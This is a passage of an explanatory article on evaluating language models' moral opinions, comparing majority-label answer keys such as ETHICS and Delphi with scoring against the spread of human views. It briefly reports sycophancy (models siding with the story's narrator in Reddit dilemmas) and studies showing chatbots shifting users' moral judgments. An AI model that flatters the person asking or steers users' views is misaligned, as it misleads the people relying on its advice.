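# One Correct Answer or the Spread of Human Views: Evaluating the Moral Opinions of Language Models

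## How a moral question becomes a test item

Language models are computer programs that learn to write from very large collections of text. They power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which people ask about family quarrels, medical decisions and politics. To test the moral opinions these models express, researchers usually use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers.

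A scoring rule for arithmetic is easy to choose because each sum has one right answer that anyone can check. People don't agree as widely on any answer key for moral questions. Some researchers still score a model against one correct answer per question, while others score it against the distribution of answers in a human population. Others have proposed accepting any reasonable answer and grading the reasons, or rewarding a model for expressing uncertainty or staying neutral.

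An invented example makes the options easier to compare. Suppose a polling firm asks 1,000 adults whether it is morally acceptable to move a parent with dementia into a care home against the parent's wishes. 700 of them answer "acceptable" and 300 answer "unacceptable". A researcher then puts the same question to a language model, and could grade the reply in at least four ways:

- Match the majority. "Acceptable" earns the point because most people chose it, and "unacceptable" earns nothing.
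- Match the shares. The researcher asks the model many times over and checks how close its answers come to 70% and 30%.
- Accept either answer if the model defends it well, for instance by weighing the parent's safety and the family's exhaustion against the parent's right to decide.
- Reward the model for declining to take a side, or for admitting that it is unsure.

A flat "acceptable" passes under the majority rule and fails under a rule that rewards neutrality, so the choice of rule can decide the result. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) reviewed 69 papers that test the moral competence of language models. In 52 (75%), the researchers compared the model's verdicts with a reference standard, such as the judgments of crowd workers or experts. Only 10 (15%) assessed whether a verdict was reasonable, whether or not it matched a particular reference.

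### The parts of a test item

A test item consists of a question, an answer format, a group of people who supply the standard, and a score. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) built its items from an online forum, and its procedure shows roughly how many decisions go into each one.

The forum is r/AmITheAsshole, a section of Reddit where users describe a personal conflict and strangers judge who was at fault. Russo and colleagues collected 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024, with 684,360 replies. They kept the replies that found the poster either at fault or not at fault, and dropped those that blamed everyone, blamed no one or asked for more information. Language models learn from Reddit and might have memorized a thread, so the researchers used a model to rewrite each story in neutral terms and discarded every story that the model could still trace to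 the forum. This left 1,618 dilemmas, about 7% of the posts, with 51,776 human judgments, or roughly 32 per dilemma. Each answer is either "acceptable" or "unacceptable", and the score is the gap between the share of commenters who chose "acceptable" and the share of the model's replies that did. The commenters are Reddit users who chose to reply, not a national sample.

Of the 69 papers reviewed by Snoswell and colleagues, 37 used artificial dilemmas such as the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone diverts it towards one person. Only 14 used cases from real life.

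The answer options in a poll can change what people appear to think. Each May the polling firm Gallup reads Americans a list of behaviours and asks whether they personally believe each one is morally acceptable or morally wrong. The trend tables in Gallup's *Values and Beliefs* (2026) show that in 2025, 49% called abortion acceptable, 40% called it wrong, and fewer than 1 in 200 volunteered that it was not a moral issue. A few weeks before that poll, the Pew Research Center asked its own panel a similar question but offered "not a moral issue" as a third option. *What Do Americans Consider Immoral?* (Evans and Corichi, 2026) reports that 31% chose that option, 47% chose "morally wrong" and 21% chose "morally acceptable". The most common answer was "acceptable" in Gallup's poll and "wrong" in Pew's. The polls differ in other ways too (Gallup interviews by telephone, for example), but these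 differences seem unlikely to explain a change of that size.

Formats constrain models as well. One test prompt in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) limits the model to the letters A and B and forbids any reply that starts with "I cannot". A researcher who uses that prompt cannot tell whether the model would otherwise have declined to answer.

Elicitation is the usual name for the procedure a researcher uses to get a model's answer, including the wording and format. Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, studied how much elicitation matters, using 1.1 million replies from eight models in six languages to as many as 105 short moral stories. Most ways of asking and reading gave similar patterns of judgment. The exception was a negative question, such as "Isn't it wrong to…?", when the scorer looked only at the opening "yes" or "no"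 and interpreted it by a preset rule. Patterns read from that one word correlated at a median of 0.67 with patterns read from the full sentence of the same replies. The full-sentence patterns correlated at 0.94 with what the models wrote when free to answer in their own words. A "yes" to a negative question can mean either that the act is wrong or that it isn't, and languages differ in which meaning is conventional.

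### Labels and distributions

A gold label is the one answer that a benchmark counts as correct for a question. Sometimes an expert or the benchmark's designer supplies it. Often researchers recruit a group of people, called annotators, and use the answer that most of them gave, which makes the gold label a majority label. In the care-home example the majority label is "acceptable", and it doesn't record that 300 people disagreed. *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) reports that researchers across machine learning conventionally treat variation among annotators as noise and try to minimise it, on the assumption that there is a single true answer.

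The alternative is to keep the share of people who chose each answer, which is called the human distribution. For the care-home question, it is 70% "acceptable" and 30% "unacceptable". The group of people who answered is the reference population. Work outside ethics often calls the human distribution a "soft label". *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example from a competition on predicting disagreement. Four annotators rated how sarcastic a reply of "hi" was on a scale from 1 to 6, and their ratings were 1, 3, 1 and 2. The human distribution is 50% on 1, 25% on 2 and 25% on 3. With so few annotators, one person changing their rating shifts the distribution by 25 percentage points, so a human distribution is less reliable when it comes from fewer people.

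A model distribution is the share or probability of each answer a model gives to the same question. Russo and colleagues obtain it by asking the model as many times as there are human judgments and counting the answers. If a dilemma has 32 human judgments and the model answers "acceptable" in 24 of 32 tries, the model distribution is 75% to 25%. A language model writes one small piece of text at a time and computes a probability for every possible next piece, so a researcher with access to those numbers can read off the probabilities of "A" and "B" directly instead of asking repeatedly. A third method is to ask the model to state percentages. In the survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) warn against treating these three measurements as interchangeable.

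A contested question is one on which large parts of the reference population give different answers. In Gallup's 2026 poll, doctor-assisted suicide (49% acceptable, 45% wrong) and medical testing on animals (45% acceptable, 48% wrong) are clearly contested, while extramarital affairs (7% acceptable, 89% wrong) are not. No agreed threshold separates the two groups. Russo and colleagues do without one by recording a consensus level for each dilemma, which is the share of people on the larger side and runs from 0.5 for an even split to 1.0 for unanimity. The care-home question has a consensus level of 0.7, and the remaining 30% is a large part of a population by most readings. Gambling had nearly the same split in Pew's survey, where 29% called it morally wrong and 70% did not, but that 70% includes the 50% of respondents who said it was not a moral issue.

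### Three kinds of pluralism

Matching the shares is only one way for a model to take account of disagreement. Most researchers now describe the options using terms from *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), which sets out a roadmap for AI systems that serve people with different values.

They first separate correct answers from reasonable ones. An answer is correct if someone can conclusively verify it, or if the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would agree with it. It is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree. By these definitions, the care-home question probably has two reasonable answers and no correct one, since 70% is hard to call an overwhelming majority.

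Overton pluralism means presenting all the reasonable answers to a question in one response. The name comes from the "Overton window", a political science term for the range of views that the public considers acceptable. Formally, if W(x) is the set of reasonable answers to a question x, the model's output must include every answer in W(x) and no others. Asked about the care home, such a model would give the case for and against the move. Someone has to decide which answers belong in the window, and Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that a badly drawn one produces false balance. A model that may only print A or B cannot be Overton pluralistic.

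A model has steerable pluralism if it answers faithfully from whatever perspective the user asks for. If the user asks for the view of someone who puts a patient's own wishes above everything else, the model should answer "unacceptable" and give reasons that such a person would recognise. The main worry is stereotyping, particularly when the perspective is as broad as a nationality or a religion.

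Distributional pluralism is the property of giving each answer as often as a stated population gives it. In the formal definition, a model M is distributionally pluralistic with respect to a reference population G if, for a given prompt x, M is as likely to provide response y as G is. Wu and Bodhwani write the condition as

P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

where P_M is the model distribution, P_H the human distribution and g the group that the researcher has named as the reference. The sign is "approximately equal" partly because nobody knows P_H exactly. Gallup, for example, puts a margin of 5 percentage points either way on each of its moral questions. In the care-home example, a distributionally pluralistic model would say "acceptable" in about 70 of 100 separate conversations and "unacceptable" in about 30. Any one user would see only one of the two answers. Sorensen and colleagues point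 out that such a model also repeats harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity, and that it is unclear whose distribution a general-purpose chatbot ought to match.

These properties can conflict, and Sorensen and colleagues concede that one model may be unable to have all of them. The properties also match the four ways of grading only loosely. Requiring a model to match the shares tests distributional pluralism. Accepting any well-defended answer is more lenient than Overton pluralism, since a model can pass by arguing for one side without mentioning the other. Declining to take a side corresponds to none of the three, because a model can stay neutral either by listing every reasonable view or by changing the subject.

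### Judgments, opinions and predictions

Benchmarks tend to mix different kinds of question that sound alike. A moral judgment on a case concerns what a particular person did or should do, as in the Reddit dilemmas. An opinion on a public issue concerns what a society should allow or require. People's answers to the two can differ, and Gallup tells its respondents to set the law aside when they judge whether a behaviour is moral. In its 2026 poll, 41% called abortion morally wrong, but only 17% wanted it illegal in all circumstances. A benchmark designer who substituted answers about the law for answers about morality would get a different distribution of human views, and quite possibly a different majority label.

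Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced ETHICS, one of the best-known moral benchmarks, in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* to assess a model's knowledge of basic moral concepts. They describe the task as predicting widespread moral judgments about short scenarios. Such a prediction is a factual claim about what other people think, and a person can make it accurately while disagreeing with the majority. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model knows what people commonly say, but weaker evidence of what the model itself would say or do.

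When the standard is a distribution, a model can match it in two ways. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes emulation, where the model answers as one individual after another and the researcher adds up the results, from estimation, where the model states the population's percentages directly. The researchers tested both on 59 questions about economic issues from a Pew survey, comparing "base" models, trained only to continue text, with versions trained further to act as assistants. They measured error as the fraction of answers that would have to change for the model's distribution to match the human one. The assistant version of the largest open model had an average error of 0.185 when estimating and 0.427 when emulating. The base version was worse at estimating (0.223) but much better at emulating (0.274). Guessing an even split would have given an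 error of 0.271. Grief-Albert and colleagues think that earlier studies reached conflicting results largely because they did not separate the two tasks.

Neither task involves asking the model for its own view. A model might correctly estimate that 70% of adults accept the care-home decision and still answer "unacceptable" every time someone asks for its own view.

### What people do with the scores

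Developers can turn a score into a training target. Hendrycks and colleagues suggested in 2020 that the ability ETHICS measures might help to steer chatbots and eventually to restrain systems that learn by trial and error. Snoswell and colleagues hope that good evaluations will yield verifiers, which are automatic graders whose marks serve as the reward in training. Training with a grader that checks for the majority label pushes the model towards the majority's answer even on contested questions, while training with one that checks for the human distribution pushes the model to vary its answers.

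People also read scores as evidence of a model's values, but matching answers may be weak evidence of them. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) treats benchmark accuracy as only one layer of evidence and also compares the reasons that people and models give. In one group of items derived from ETHICS, annotators judge whether an excuse for not doing something is reasonable, then classify the reason for their judgment, for example that the excuse is irrelevant or morally wrong. A person might reject an excuse because it has nothing to do with the duty, while a model rejects it as immoral. A benchmark that records only the verdict would count this as agreement.

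## The case for scoring against a single correct answer

The case for a single correct answer starts with acts that almost everyone condemns. Delphi, a language model that researchers trained to judge everyday acts, called "performing genocide" wrong but answered "okay" when they added "if it creates jobs". Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) list this among Delphi's mistakes in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*. Calling it a mistake assumes that the question has a right answer, which few people would dispute in this case.

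Scoring models this way requires only that enough moral questions have one correct answer, not that all of them do. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, a later paper on the same model, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) cite work in comparative law, anthropology, psychology and philosophy that finds important similarities between people's moral systems. These similarities make them optimistic that people widely agree on some moral matters.

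On those matters a model must be able to fail the test, and an answer key is the simplest way to make that possible. A key is also easy to reuse. Two laboratories that apply the same key to the same replies will get the same score, and a researcher in 2026 can run a test from 2020 without recruiting anyone. Grading a model's reasons is harder to repeat. Snoswell and colleagues found that nearly all the papers that graded the quality of moral reasoning used human graders.

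Scoring against a single correct answer also makes more sense for systems that act. Suppose 95 of 100 people say that an AI agent shouldn't use a credit card number it finds in a stranger's email, and 5 say that it may. An agent that reproduced those shares would use the card about once in every 20 times it found one. That would be accurate in a simulated opinion poll but unacceptable in software that can make payments. Legal rules may not be enough to prevent harmful acts either. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a five-year-old girl scouting for the Taliban. Even if the law allowed a machine to kill her, they write, it would not follow that the machine generally should.

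### Building the ETHICS benchmark

The ETHICS benchmark of Hendrycks and colleagues shows how researchers can produce such an answer key on a large scale. It contains over 130,000 examples in five domains, four of which correspond to traditions in moral philosophy and one to everyday moral intuition. The researchers used more than one theory partly because different people support different theories and because one theory may make up for another's practical limitations.

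| Domain | What the model must decide | Example | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice | Whether a reason for unequal treatment, or a claim to deserve something, is reasonable | A cleaner claims to deserve a new car from the boss | 27,000 |
| Virtue ethics | Whether a character trait fits a scene | Eric holds the lift door for a running man: "polite"? | 38,000 |
| Deontology (duties and rules) | Whether an excuse or a supposed duty is reasonable | Asked to walk the dog, someone replies that it went out 30 minutes ago | 25,000 |
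| Utilitarianism (well-being) | Which of two events is more pleasant for the person involved | Eating a sour apple, or a sour laundry pod | 23,000 |
| Commonsense morality | Whether the narrator clearly did something wrong | "I kicked my dog" | 22,000 |

In two of these domains, the "correct answer" is a judgment about what a reasonable person could say. The commonsense domain has two labels, "clearly wrong" and "not clearly wrong", and the second covers everything from kindness to mildly dubious behaviour.

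Most of the examples were written by workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, who first had to pass a qualification test. For many tasks they wrote pairs of nearly identical scenarios with different answers, such as a customer who gets too much change and keeps it, and one who hands it back. This makes it harder for a model to score well by reacting to single words.

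Other workers then relabelled the examples. In justice, deontology and commonsense morality, five workers labelled each example, and the researchers kept it if at least four agreed. In virtue ethics, all three workers had to agree on a trait. For utilitarianism, seven workers ranked the events again, and the researchers kept a set if a majority agreed with every comparison between adjacent events. The longer commonsense stories came from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole. The researchers counted the upvotes on comments that gave a clear verdict, and kept stories with at least 100 votes if 95% or more were for the same verdict.

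They also avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment, and removed Reddit stories that were highly political or sexual. All the annotators were English speakers from the United States, Canada and Great Britain.

The resulting test was hard enough that models of the time could fail it. In justice, deontology and virtue ethics, a model gets credit only if it labels every example in a related group correctly, so random guessing scores 6% to 8%. The best model in 2020 averaged 71.0% across the five domains on the ordinary test set and 47.9% on a harder set of examples that were difficult for two smaller models.

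Hendrycks and colleagues checked whether the labels hold outside the countries that supplied them (Appendix C). Ten English-speaking workers in India relabelled each short commonsense example in the test set, and the researchers took the majority answer, breaking ties at random. This answer matched the existing label 93.9% of the time. In the main text, they write that the other 6.1% suggests some disagreement about the ground truth across cultures. In the appendix, however, they suspect that many of the mismatches come from idioms and other misunderstandings, and that culture may account for a small fraction. They report no follow-up that could separate the two explanations.

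The 93.9% agreement is encouraging, but the comparison is a fairly weak test of universality. It compares one majority with another, so an example on which six of the ten Indian workers agreed counts as much as one on which all ten did. The Indian workers also saw only examples that had passed filtering by the original annotators, and only from one of the five domains.

### Does filtering make the answer true by construction?

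A critic can object that this procedure guarantees its own result. If researchers discard the examples on which workers disagree, high agreement on the rest is no evidence that moral questions in general have single answers.

Hendrycks and colleagues state that their examples are not ambiguous dilemmas, and that they aren't interested in having models classify such dilemmas. This seems a good partial defence of scoring against a single answer. A driving theory test also leaves out situations on which instructors disagree, and it can still identify a learner who doesn't know what a red light means. Even Snoswell and colleagues, who want the field to give up on moral ground truth, make an exception for "extreme cases". Much of the dispute is therefore about which cases count as clear.

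The filter draws that line less sharply than the objection assumes. Take the care-home question, with its split of 70% to 30%. If five workers answer independently, the probability that at least four of them agree is

0.7⁵ + 5(0.7⁴)(0.3) + 5(0.3⁴)(0.7) + 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.56

A question that divides people 70 to 30 would pass a four-out-of-five check more than half the time. In about 3% of cases, it would pass with the minority's answer as its gold label. Even a question that splits people evenly would pass 37.5% of the time. ETHICS probably contains few such questions, because the researchers asked for clear cases. But this means the instructions to the writers and the choice of topics must be keeping out many of the contested questions that readers might assume the relabelling removed.

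The Reddit stories have the opposite problem, because a threshold of 95% agreement with at least 100 votes would exclude almost all divided stories. Hendrycks and colleagues also built a separate set of about 1,000 contentious stories, for which the vote was within 10 percentage points of an even split. ETHICS therefore has no long stories on which 70% or 80% of the votes went one way, though a great deal of ordinary moral disagreement falls in that range.

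The researchers used the contentious stories to test whether models could tell clear cases from disputed ones. They measured how often a model was less certain about a contentious story than about a clear one, where guessing would score 50%. Three models scored 56%, 58% and 69%. These models are old and current ones may do much better, but the result shows that a model can learn the answers to clear cases without learning to tell them from disputed ones. A high score on ETHICS is evidence about the kind of question ETHICS contains, so a developer who wants to know how a model handles euthanasia needs another test.

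### Delphi and the argument over crowd verdicts

The restriction to clear cases disappeared in October 2021, when the Allen Institute for AI put Delphi online and let anyone type in any act and receive a verdict. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, the institute initially billed the site as a "moral machine". Visitors soon got the site to give racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers, and within days it carried a disclaimer. Jiang and colleagues later counted more than four million queries.

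The researchers trained Delphi on the Commonsense Norm Bank, 1.7 million moral judgments they assembled from existing datasets, including part of ETHICS. They used templates to produce some of these judgments. For example, they turned the rule "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" into one statement for Delphi to agree with and a reversed one ("it is rude…") for it to reject. The annotators behind the source datasets were mainly educated, white Americans.

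To measure accuracy, the researchers had three crowd workers judge whether each of Delphi's answers to 1,000 unseen examples was plausible, and took the majority view. By this measure, 92.8% of Delphi's answers were plausible, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, a general-purpose model from 2020 that was given no examples to learn from. Delphi could also adjust its answers to context. It rated killing a bear wrong, killing one to save a child okay, and killing one to please a child wrong. It was less reliable with irrelevant details, rating drum practice "okay" at 12:15 pm and "rude" at 12:30.

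*A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021) responded within weeks of Delphi's release. The revised critique, *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022), applies several of the same objections to ETHICS. Talat and colleagues mainly object that the Delphi team collected descriptions of what people think and then presented the average as a moral verdict. In their view, a model that produces sentences like "it's wrong" can't be merely descriptive, because such sentences tell people how to act, whatever the researchers intended.

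The critics compare this with a famous contest in which a crowd guessed the weight of an ox, and the average guess came very close to the truth. They argue that treating the two alike is a category error, because anyone can check an ox's weight, but morality has no single verifiable answer. Majorities also hold views that the critics consider plainly unethical, such as prejudice against Roma people in some parts of Europe. A relabelling rule based on agreement does not filter out a prejudice that nearly all the annotators share.

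Talat and colleagues also object that Delphi's data mixes moral judgments with other kinds, such as whether someone with an allergy should drink soy milk. They call the result of crowd-sourcing verdicts "populism without democracy", because it is hard to say who is responsible for them. No particular person or organisation holds the view, and the people it affects have nobody to argue with.

Jiang and colleagues, the team behind Delphi, replied in a revised version of their first paper. They distinguish between "people think abandoning babies is bad", which is a fact about people, and "abandoning babies is bad", which is a moral claim, and they say Delphi's outputs are of the first type. They compare Delphi to the World Values Survey, whose researchers have asked people in many countries about their values since 1981 without endorsing the answers. Treating the most common opinion as the one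 everybody should follow would take further arguments, which they don't offer, and they don't endorse using Delphi for human decisions. They also reject the charge that conflicting judgments are a useless starting point, since moral philosophers routinely begin with intuitions that contradict each other and work towards consistent principles.

The last of these points is persuasive, but the comparison with the survey is weaker. The World Values Survey breaks its results down by country or region, so a reader can see whose opinion each figure describes. Delphi printed "it's wrong" without identifying a population or showing how many people disagreed, so a user would naturally read it as a verdict. In a concession that matters for benchmarks, Jiang and colleagues accept in their reply that their evaluation imposed prescriptive standards, including the gold labels they made by majority vote.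 They defend this by arguing that no method can represent every viewpoint at once.

By 2025 the team was describing Delphi as a system that predicts the moral judgments of US participants, a much narrower description than "moral machine". They also tested a hybrid version that combines the crowd's judgments with ten written moral principles, such as "do not kill". It did 3.7% better on morally charged trick questions that users had submitted to the public site, and 2.0% worse on the Norm Bank. The drop is small and might be a side effect of the engineering, but it is also what one would expect if written principles sometimes conflict with the crowd's answers.

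### How common the method is

Researchers have kept using answer keys despite these criticisms. The table breaks down the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues reviewed, which they found between March and July 2025. A paper can appear in several rows.

| What the researchers did | Papers (of 69) |
|---|---|
| Asked models for verdicts | 68 |
| Compared verdicts with a reference standard | 52 |
| Asked models to justify their verdicts | 33 |
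| Checked consistency across similar cases or repeated questions | 28 |
| Graded the quality of the reasoning | 27 |
| Tested whether users could steer a model's moral outlook | 13 |
| Judged whether verdicts were reasonable | 10 |
| Had people compare human and machine answers without knowing which was which | 7 |

Some of the 52 papers take their standard from experts rather than from majority labels. The count also stops in mid-2025, when the field was doubling about every 14 months. But studies from 2026 still use the same answer keys, sometimes for purposes their makers didn't foresee.

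In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) asked whether models can acquire moral judgment without human labels. They began with four open models that had learned only to continue text. An algorithm searched for a set of labels for the examples in which the model could predict each label from all the others and no labels contradicted one another. The researchers could then train the model further on the labels it had produced.

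They used the Norm Bank and ETHICS as the standard for judging whether this worked. On a sample of 2,024 Norm Bank items, the algorithm's labels matched the human ones at least 81% of the time for all four models. This was about as good as training on human labels, or better. In the commonsense part of ETHICS, agreement for one model rose from 67% to 96%. The gains were smallest on the utilitarian questions, where the same model rose from 49% to 60%.

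Alizadeh and colleagues give disagreement between annotators as one reason to avoid human labels in training, but they still used crowd workers' labels to judge whether the training succeeded. They needed some fixed key to show that the method had any effect. But the 96% then shows only that the model's most coherent set of labels is close to what English-speaking crowd workers said around 2020. The researchers interpret this as a sign of latent moral reasoning. The models may instead have seen some of the answers, since ETHICS has been public for years and Snoswell and colleagues warn that newer models may have trained on widely available moral benchmarks.

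### Where gold labels come from

A gold label can come from a majority vote, which is what critics usually have in mind, but it can also come from experts or from a developer's written rules. The source determines what a researcher can conclude when a model fails.

A majority-vote label shows how most of the people surveyed answered a question when asked in a particular way, but it can't show that they were right. Jiang and colleagues see an advantage in this method because the researchers' own moral views influence it less than if the team wrote the principles itself. In clear cases, disagreement with the label is also a practical warning, because a model that departs from what nearly everyone thinks will probably alarm its users.

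Majority labels also have a technical weakness. Snoswell and colleagues point out that different ways of combining judgments give different results, and that the combined judgments may be inconsistent even when each person's judgments are consistent.

| | Did he promise not to? | Would such a promise still bind him? | Did he break a binding promise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
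| Annotator 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Annotator 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each annotator is consistent, but the majority holds that he made a promise, that the promise binds him and that he broke no binding promise. To get full marks on a benchmark with all three questions, a model would have to contradict itself.

A model's agreement with expert labels supports the claim that it meets a professional standard. Snoswell and colleagues cite work by Balas and colleagues (2024), in which an expert panel assessed GPT-4 on eight cases in medical ethics. Expert labels make most sense where a profession has settled norms, such as the rules on patient confidentiality, and where the expert knows facts that crowd workers don't. When experts disagree, the label depends on who sat on the panel, and panels tend to be small. Philosophers can also use their expertise differently, by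 writing detailed rubrics for grading reasons.

**Written rules.** A developer can write down how a model should behave and derive the labels from those rules, without taking a vote. If a company's policy says that its chatbot must never reveal a user's medical details to relatives, a tester can write a hundred requests for such details and count every disclosure as a failure. The labels support a claim about compliance, which may be the most important claim for a safety-critical system, but they don't show that the policy is good. A published rule partly answers Talat and colleagues' complaint about responsibility, because it has an identifiable author and a text that people can dispute.

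Written rules can also come from outside the company. The Delphi team combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people to produce 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". They counted every disagreement as an error. Delphi's error rate was 1.3%, and it fell to 0.2% when the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right". Alizadeh and colleagues reused the test and found the same pattern in all of their models. The first wording is ambiguous, because rejecting it could mean that poor people don't have the right or that in some places they can't exercise it. Both count as bias under the answer key.

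## The case for reproducing the spread of human views

Researchers who score models against the distribution of human answers want to keep the minority answers that a majority-label answer key discards. They argue that disagreement often carries information, that majority labels hide the views of particular groups, and that a chatbot with millions of users will narrow the range of opinion if it gives everyone the same answer.

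### Disagreement as information

Annotators sometimes disagree for reasons unrelated to the question, such as getting tired, clicking the wrong button or misreading the instructions. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls this noise, and separates it from disagreement that arises because people have to draw on their own beliefs and experiences to answer. Researchers can reduce noise by correcting mistakes or writing clearer instructions, but clearer instructions for the care-home question probably wouldn't change the minds of the 300 people who answered "unacceptable".

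Much of the early work on this distinction concerned language, not ethics. According to *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), Aroyo and Welty argued that annotators often disagree because an item is ambiguous, not because someone made an error. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) asked people to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They found that disagreement persisted as they collected more ratings, and that noise alone could not explain it.

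If people keep disagreeing about what follows from a sentence, we should expect them to disagree about moral questions such as those about care homes. But persistent disagreement can also come from a misunderstanding that a whole group shares, as Hendrycks and colleagues suspected when Indian workers read American idioms. A researcher who keeps the full distribution of answers preserves these misunderstandings along with moral differences.

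### Who loses the vote

The annotators in the minority are often not a random selection. In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) cite a study by Waseem (2016) in which feminist and anti-racist activists systematically disagreed with crowd workers about hate speech. In another study they cite, people from the communities discussed in gang-related tweets labelled those tweets differently from graduate students. Such annotators are rare on crowd-work platforms, so they are usually outvoted. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) similarly argues that the majority label can hide disagreement from the group that a possibly hateful statement targets. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data annotation, calls majority voting "a primary site of demographic discrimination".

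Most of this evidence concerns offensive language, where the targets plausibly know something that other annotators don't. In a quarrel over who should pay for a wedding, it is less clear that the minority has special knowledge. The care-home question may be closer to the offensive language cases. If most of the 300 people who answered "unacceptable" were over 75, the majority label would hide the opinion of those most likely to face such a move.

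A model can learn from the minority's answers without becoming less accurate. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues used 27,665 social media posts that 18 annotators had checked for hate speech, and a second collection that 82 annotators had labelled for emotions. Their main model learned to predict each annotator's label separately, and they then took a majority vote of the predictions. Across seven tasks, this vote predicted the majority label at least as well as a model trained only on majority labels. The spread of the predictions was also a better guide to disagreement among the annotators than the usual measures of a model's uncertainty.

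However, a distribution protects minorities less than this argument suggests, because it records how many people dissented but not who they were. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical case with two groups of equal size, in which 80% of the first group and 20% of the second choose answer A. A model that swaps the two groups' answers is badly wrong about both, yet it still matches the overall 50–50 split.

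### One answer for millions of users

If a million people ask the same chatbot the care-home question and it always gives the majority's answer, they all hear "acceptable". If each of them instead asked a randomly chosen adult from the poll, about 300,000 would hear "unacceptable". Sorensen and colleagues argue that AI systems should reflect and support human diversity, partly because exposure to diverse ideas improves deliberation.

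This argument assumes that chatbots can change people's moral views. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that they can. The researchers set up two versions of GPT-4o, one that argued from moral rules and another that argued from consequences. They had 124 people judge 20 moral dilemmas on their own. A week later, each person discussed the dilemmas with one of the two chatbots and judged them again. Each chatbot strengthened the inclination it argued for and left the other roughly unchanged. Straight after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their inclination towards rules and 0.98 in that towards consequences. Two weeks later, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73.

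Lyu and colleagues programmed their chatbots to argue from the same framework in all 20 discussions, which probably made them more one-sided than any chatbot people ordinarily use. Their result makes the worry about narrowing plausible, but it doesn't measure how much narrowing has happened. The worry also doesn't specifically favour reproducing the human distribution, because a chatbot that set out both sides for every user would avoid the problem too.

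### From Scruples to whole distributions

In *SCRUPLES*, Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2021) had models predict how the judgments of r/AmITheAsshole users would be distributed across five verdicts: the author is in the wrong, the other person is, everybody is, nobody is, or the story needs more detail. In one anecdote, the author shuts the door on a salesperson before the man can speak, and all seven people who gave a verdict blamed the salesperson. The dataset contains 32,766 anecdotes posted between November 2018 and April 2019, with 626,714 judgments. *ETHICS* kept only the forum's near-unanimous stories, but *SCRUPLES* kept the divided ones too.

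The researchers said their aim was descriptive. They wanted AI systems to anticipate the norms of the communities they work in, including which situations would divide people. They followed Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's recommendation to model the whole distribution of responses, and added statistics for estimating the best score any model could achieve on divided questions. Many of their distributions are rough because the median anecdote has only eight judgments, so one person's change of mind would move 12.5% of the total.

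Sorensen and colleagues turned the idea into general advice for evaluators in 2024. They observe that researchers often compare average answers to find which group a model most resembles, and they recommend comparing distributions instead. An average can be misleading. If half of a population rates an act 1 out of 5 and the other half rates it 5, the average is 3. A model that always answers 3 matches this average, although nobody in the population gave that rating.

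Sorensen and colleagues suggest combining the distribution with a window of reasonable answers, to keep such a model from repeating harmful views in proportion to their popularity. Suppose that 60% of people would let a shoplifter off with a warning, 35% want a fine and 5% want to cut off the shoplifter's hand. If the window excludes the last answer, the model gives only the other two, in their original ratio, or about 63% and 37% of the time.

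A minimum popularity threshold excludes only unpopular views. It would allow the prejudice against Roma people that Talat and colleagues say is a majority view in some parts of Europe. A developer would have to exclude that prejudice on other grounds, and Sorensen and colleagues' definition of a reasonable answer allows extra restrictions, such as safety. A list of forbidden answers is a partial answer key, but that seems acceptable, since hardly anyone wants a model to vary its answer on genocide. Supporters of distributions still need someone to make moral judgments before anyone counts opinions.

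### The pluralistic moral gap

Russo and colleagues applied this approach to moral advice, using the 1,618 rewritten Reddit dilemmas and 51,776 human judgments described earlier. They rewrote the posts to prevent memorization and to reduce sycophancy, the tendency of models to side with whoever is telling the story. On the original posts, models matched the commenters well when more than 90% of them supported the narrator (a distance of 0.12, where 0 is a perfect match), and much less well when more than 90% blamed the narrator (more than 0.35).

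GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrote the stories and checked each result three times for traces of the forum. After the rewriting, the two distances were 0.12 and 0.14, so most of the bias towards the narrator was gone. The researchers also gave 100 people either original or rewritten stories, with multiple-choice questions about the narrator, the issue and the disputed action. Readers of the rewritten stories chose the most common answer among readers of the originals 86% to 92% of the time. The rewriting seems to have preserved the facts, though the 7% of stories that passed the filter may not be typical of the forum.

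The researchers asked the models for a short reason with each verdict. Written as a formula, the gap between the human and model shares for dilemma *i* is

Δᵢ = | Pᵢ(human says "acceptable") − Pᵢ(model says "acceptable") |

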